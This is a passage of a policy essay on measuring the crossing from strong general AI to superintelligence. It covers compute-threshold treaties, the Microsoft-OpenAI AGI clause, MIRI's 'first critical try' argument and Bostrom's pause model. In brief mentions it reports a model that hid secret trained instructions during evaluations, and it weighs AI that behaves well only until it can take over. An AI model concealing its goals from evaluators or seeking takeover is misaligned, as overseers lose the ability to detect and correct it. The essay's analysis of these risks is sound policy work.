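The figures are lower for real work. OpenAI estimates in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That suggests a time horizon of a few hours, well below METR's figures for software tasks. Naam estimates that AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google with 80% reliability. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

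The evidence from public models points to fast progress without a large jump, and the level they have reached depends heavily on the kind of task. This evidence doesn't show whether progress would stay smooth once models surpassed humans on every kind of task, because no model has done that.

### A problem nobody had solved

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows that AI can help produce a result that no person had reached. Mathematicians had been trying to prove the hypothesis since 1859, so in a sense we can use the proof to compare AI with a very large group of experts over 167 years. But a human mathematician guided the approach, at least until near the end, so the proof doesn't show what the AI could have done alone.

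A proof is also all-or-nothing. The day before the proof was complete, every AI system would have scored zero on a test whose only question was the hypothesis, however close it was to a proof. The date of the proof therefore shows when AI passed this test, but not whether its mathematical ability jumped.

In October 2026 OpenAI posted solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so the model solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Genewein and colleagues also list AI results in theoretical computer science, including candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard certain logic problems are. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, according to Lance Fortnow's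 *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026). AI seems to be solving a growing number of open problems while still failing at most of those it attempts, which looks more like gradual progress through problems of different difficulty than a single threshold.

Even a long list of solved problems wouldn't establish superintelligence, because the problems come mainly from fields where computers can check the answers. Running a company or negotiating a treaty might need abilities that AI still lacks.

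### What a test of superintelligence would need

No test yet compares AI with large groups of experts across all domains. A useful one would need tasks without a maximum score, such as designing a better battery or a faster delivery network. Its designers would have to choose the domains before seeing the results and include work that takes years to judge. They would also have to keep the tasks secret so developers couldn't train models on them.

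Human performance is harder to measure. Genewein and colleagues' standard of 200,000 expert-years would cost $30 billion for a single problem at $150,000 per expert per year, even if somebody could recreate the technology of 2010. A smaller test could give the same task to one expert, a team of 10 and a team of 100, each for a year. With five tasks in each of 20 domains, this test would take 11,100 expert-years and cost about $1.7 billion.

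The results could then be used to express the AI's lead as a number of human experts. Suppose the lone expert designs a battery that scores 100, the team of 10 reaches 110, and the team of 100 reaches 120. If every tenfold increase in team size kept adding 10 points, an AI that scored 135 would match about 3,200 experts. But the largest team had only 100 people, and bigger teams might gain less because they are harder to coordinate. In that case, the AI might be better than a team of any size.

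The evaluators would also have to judge work they couldn't have produced themselves. They can check a battery by charging it and a mathematical proof by running it through a proof checker. Nobody has a comparable way to check a 50-year economic plan, and an evaluator who can't tell a brilliant plan from a merely persuasive one can't measure how far ahead the AI is.

A cheaper test, which would not require hiring teams, could use problems that large organisations have already worked on for at least a decade. Evaluators could choose 200 of them, from many fields, and count how many each new model solves within a year. Choosing the problems in advance would reveal the failures as well as the successes. The comparison would still favour AI, because the problems would be ones that people had failed to solve and the AI could start from everything those people had learned.

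## Drawing a line for laws, contracts and safety plans

An evaluator who can't tell how far ahead an AI is can report the uncertainty, but a court or a weapons inspector has to decide whether somebody broke a rule. A rule therefore needs a definite trigger, even if what it regulates has no natural cut-off. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons of more than 150 kilotons underground. A 151-kiloton bomb is hardly more destructive than a 149-kiloton one, but the number gave two hostile governments a limit they could measure tests against. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) point out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that such caps prevent disputes over the meaning of vaguer wording.

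The *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe. It sets no numerical threshold for superintelligence. This works for a petition, because people who would draw the line in different places can all sign. A law based on it would have to define which systems count as superintelligent and how many scientists make a consensus, because the statement is vague about both what the prohibition covers and when it ends.

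### Limits on computing power

A draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI shows what such a prohibition might look like as a treaty. It defines superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft limits the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), or single steps of arithmetic.

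- Up to $10^{22}$ FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP, American and Chinese inspectors must approve the training.
- Above $10^{24}$ FLOP, training is illegal, apart from authorised exceptions such as medical AI.

The treaty would presume that anyone who broke these limits without authorisation was trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors would only have to count operations and wouldn't need to judge how intelligent a system was.

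Scher and colleagues call their limits best guesses, and set them low because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, so training another like it would be illegal under these limits.

Computing power is easier to police than ability because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The draft bans unmonitored clusters with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Even at full speed, a cluster of that size would take two years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP.

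But ability doesn't depend only on computing power, and the amount developers need to reach a given level falls by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, they could match DeepSeek-R1 within the legal limit about 15 months after its release. In a little over four years, training that now takes $10^{24}$ FLOP would need no permission. Progress can also come in sudden steps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, by itself cut the computing power needed about sevenfold. Their draft therefore also bans research into better AI methods. If the ban failed, a new kind of AI that needed few chips, such as the one Byrnes expects, could fall outside the limits.

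Other proposals put the line elsewhere. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set computing limits. Those four prohibit training at levels ranging from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP, a difference equal to more than six years of improvement at the rate above. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) adds that experts disagree about what to count. Some would include only a model's initial training, while others would add later training and the computing power used to run it.

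Aguirre wants to close the "gates" to AGI and superintelligence by capping the computation used to train and run AI models. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, the caps are $10^{27}$ FLOP for training and $10^{20}$ FLOP per second for running, or roughly the speed of 100,000 H100s. The speed cap matters if a developer could create a superintelligence by running more copies of an existing model, because a training cap wouldn't prevent that. But if the copies ran at several sites, inspectors would have to decide whether they formed one system.

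Aguirre would also make developers strictly liable for harm caused by an AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superior intelligence, meaning that they would pay even if they weren't careless. This rule has no exact line, and courts would apply it after something had gone wrong. The vagueness could be useful because a cautious company would stay well away from the boundary, but liability would not help after a catastrophe that left nobody to sue.

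### Tests of particular abilities

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest watching for three high-stakes capabilities instead of "AGI": sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. A system could have one of these without being generally intelligent, and each is easier to test for than general intelligence.

AI companies already use triggers of this kind. Mondaq's *The Hornet Guide To AGI And AI Risk* reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find unknown weaknesses and break into well-protected systems unaided. One drawback is that OpenAI rates its own models.

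Tests can also give the wrong answer. For example, a law that applied to models scoring at least 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would cover GPT-6.2 Astra with one set of surrounding software but not with another. A model might also hide what it can do. MIRI's *The Problem* cites a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic trained a model with secret instructions, and the model did not reveal them during evaluations.

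Capability tests also come late, because someone has to train a model before anyone can test it. Scher and colleagues prefer to stop development earlier. Once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who could run it, which is more intrusive than controlling training.

Hendrycks and colleagues also expect countries to deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. For this to work, each side has to know what would provoke sabotage. The authors list defining these thresholds among the "wicked problems" that have no purely technical solution. If rivals drew the line in different places, one might sabotage a project that the other considered harmless.

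OpenAI's leaders have proposed several lines. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes and to require safeguards before each step up. The companies would first have to agree on how to measure a step, which is difficult when a model's abilities improve at different rates.

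### The rise and fall of the AGI clause

Microsoft and OpenAI tried to make a contract depend on AGI. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes how the trigger changed. The definition in OpenAI's charter was too vague to settle a dispute over money. A later test, reportedly set at $100 billion, was based on the maximum profits due to early investors.

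Microsoft (2025) announced in October that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. The new terms also made the verdict less important, because Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first.

The panel arrangement lasted six months. In April, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement under which its payments to Microsoft run until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) reports that the panel and any duty to announce AGI are gone.

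A panel can settle a borderline case that a definition can't, but only by voting. Five experts might split three to two because they disagree about what "AGI" means, even if they agree about everything the system can do. The companies' interests also conflicted, because OpenAI stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) argues that a contractual threshold can reward delay, ambiguity and shifting definitions.

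In September 2026 Brockman, OpenAI's president, launched GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, reports that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and noted that it was no longer a contractual trigger. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he gave no definition, test or threshold. Six months earlier, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, with valuable rights at stake.

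The companies replaced a vague trigger with calendar dates, which are exact and easy to check. Dates suit a contract that only divides money, but they work less well for a safety rule, because the rule would start or expire whether or not AI had become dangerous.

### Whether near-human systems would allow practice

Safety plans also depend on what happens between strong general AI and superintelligence. MIRI argues that developers may have no chance to learn from failure:

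1. Developers make current AI behave well by letting it fail, correcting it and trying again.
2. Many of the problems that would make superintelligence dangerous don't appear in weaker, safer systems.
3. AI is unlikely to stay near human level for long, so there will be little time to practise.
4. A failure with superintelligence could kill everyone, leaving nobody to correct it.
5. So developers have to solve many of these problems on the "first critical try".

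MIRI thinks the point of no return is so hard to predict that governments should not wait and see. It wants them to prepare an "off switch" by tracking AI hardware, confining advanced work to monitored sites and deciding in advance how a shutdown would happen.

Commenters on the essay object most strongly to the third step. MIRI supports this step by claiming that AI vastly outstrips people at a task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. The commenters reply that this is false for chess, mathematics and programming. The history of chess supports them, since programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to world champion level.

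If AI stayed near human level for several years, researchers could test safety methods on it and use it to help with their work. One commenter guessed that three years at that level would make an AI takeover about a third as likely.

A defender of MIRI's view replied that slow progress doesn't remove the critical try. In the defender's analogy, a city raises a dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn it down. Whether the dragon takes a day or a decade to grow up, its keepers can only practise while it is too weak to destroy the city. If 24 things change when it becomes strong enough, the keepers might see early signs of 12 and foresee another six, but the last six would still surprise them.

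The critics answer that a difference between practice and reality isn't enough to predict failure. For example, a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The prediction depends on which differences are important, and the most worrying one is that an AI might behave well only while it is too weak to take over. The number of surprises in the dragon example is also invented.

The years of practice that a slow crossing allows would therefore help most with faults that weaker systems already show, and least with an AI that behaved well only until it had a chance to do otherwise. The practice would help only if companies stopped when they found a problem.

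The point of no return also needn't coincide with the start of superintelligence, because it depends on people's defences as well as on the AI. Better computer security could move it even if the AI stayed the same.

### Bostrom's pause at strong general AI

Bostrom recommends moving quickly to AGI and then, in many scenarios, pausing briefly before full deployment. He weighs the risk of a catastrophic launch against the deaths that superintelligence might prevent. He counts only people alive today and assumes that they have 40 years left on average, or 1,400 if superintelligence goes well.

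In a simple version of the model, the risk that a launch kills everyone starts at $p_0$ and falls at a continuous rate $r$ as safety research advances. The wait that gives people the most remaining years on average is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0 + r)}{m_0 - m_1}\right)$$

where $m_0 = 1/40$ is the yearly death rate before launch and $m_1 = 1/1400$ is the rate after a successful one. A result of zero or less means launching immediately. With a starting risk of 20%, the formula gives:

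| Fall in risk each year | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 2 years 7 months | 3.4% |
| 99% | 9 months | 0.5% |

Waiting achieves little if safety improves slowly, and people go on dying of other causes in the meantime. If safety improves very fast, researchers soon finish most of the work. The assumed 1,400 years makes a large risk look acceptable, and counting future generations too could greatly change the answer.

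Bostrom adds in his two-phase model that safety research would speed up once AGI existed, because researchers could study the real system and use it to help them. He calls this a "safety windfall". Safety progress might be very rapid for weeks or months, stay fast for about a year, and then slow down. The best pause is therefore often between a few months and a few years.

The timing of the pause matters. Suppose a 20% risk falls by a tenth each year before AGI and by half in the first year after it. A one-year pause would reduce the risk to 18% if it came before AGI, and to 10% if it started when AGI arrived. A pause that comes too early might also seem pointless and make people less willing to pause again.

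The model works without an exact cut-off, because starting a few weeks late would waste only part of the windfall. But uneven abilities could make the starting point uncertain by years. In the earlier example with ten abilities, judges who agreed on every test result could still choose dates for AGI that were four and a half years apart.

Bostrom partly avoids this problem by basing the launch decision on test results. In one version of the model, the chance that a system fails each test equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with an 80% risk fails four tests in five, so researchers would soon notice the danger. Systems with risks of 10% and 20% are hard to tell apart because both pass most tests.

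A leading company could pause without a legal definition of AGI by deciding that its system needed more work. Its pause would last only until a competitor caught up, and Bostrom puts current leads at a few months. A government could impose a longer pause, but Bostrom doubts that regulators could specify sensible criteria precisely enough.

### Which kind of sharpness each plan depends on

These plans make different assumptions about the crossing from strong general AI to superintelligence.

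| Plan | Exact cut-off | Jump in ability | Fast crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Needed before it can become law | Makes no assumption | Makes no assumption |
| MIRI's draft treaty | Supplies one, in FLOP | Fails if a jump comes below the limit | Stops early in case of one |
| Aguirre's caps | Supplies them, in FLOP and FLOP per second | Fails in the same way, with less margin | The speed cap is meant to slow AI down |
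| Deterrence by sabotage | Rivals need a shared one | A jump could come without warning | Fails if rivals can't react in time |
| OpenAI's steps | Needs one for each step | Fails if AI skips a step | Needs time for safeguards |
| The former AGI clause | Needed one | Made no assumption | Made no assumption |
| Bostrom's pause | A rough one is enough | Fails if AI jumps past AGI | Developers must be able to stop partway |

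If one training run could take a system from below human level to superintelligence, Bostrom's pause would come too late. MIRI's limit might still work, but only if the run needed more than $10^{24}$ FLOP.

A pause could also make the move from strong general AI to superintelligence more abrupt. Bostrom warns that if chips and algorithms keep improving while AI development stops, progress could be explosive when it resumes. If effective compute kept growing tenfold a year through a two-year pause, the first developer to start again could use a hundred times as much as before. An increase that would otherwise have been spread over two years of successive models could then come in a single model.
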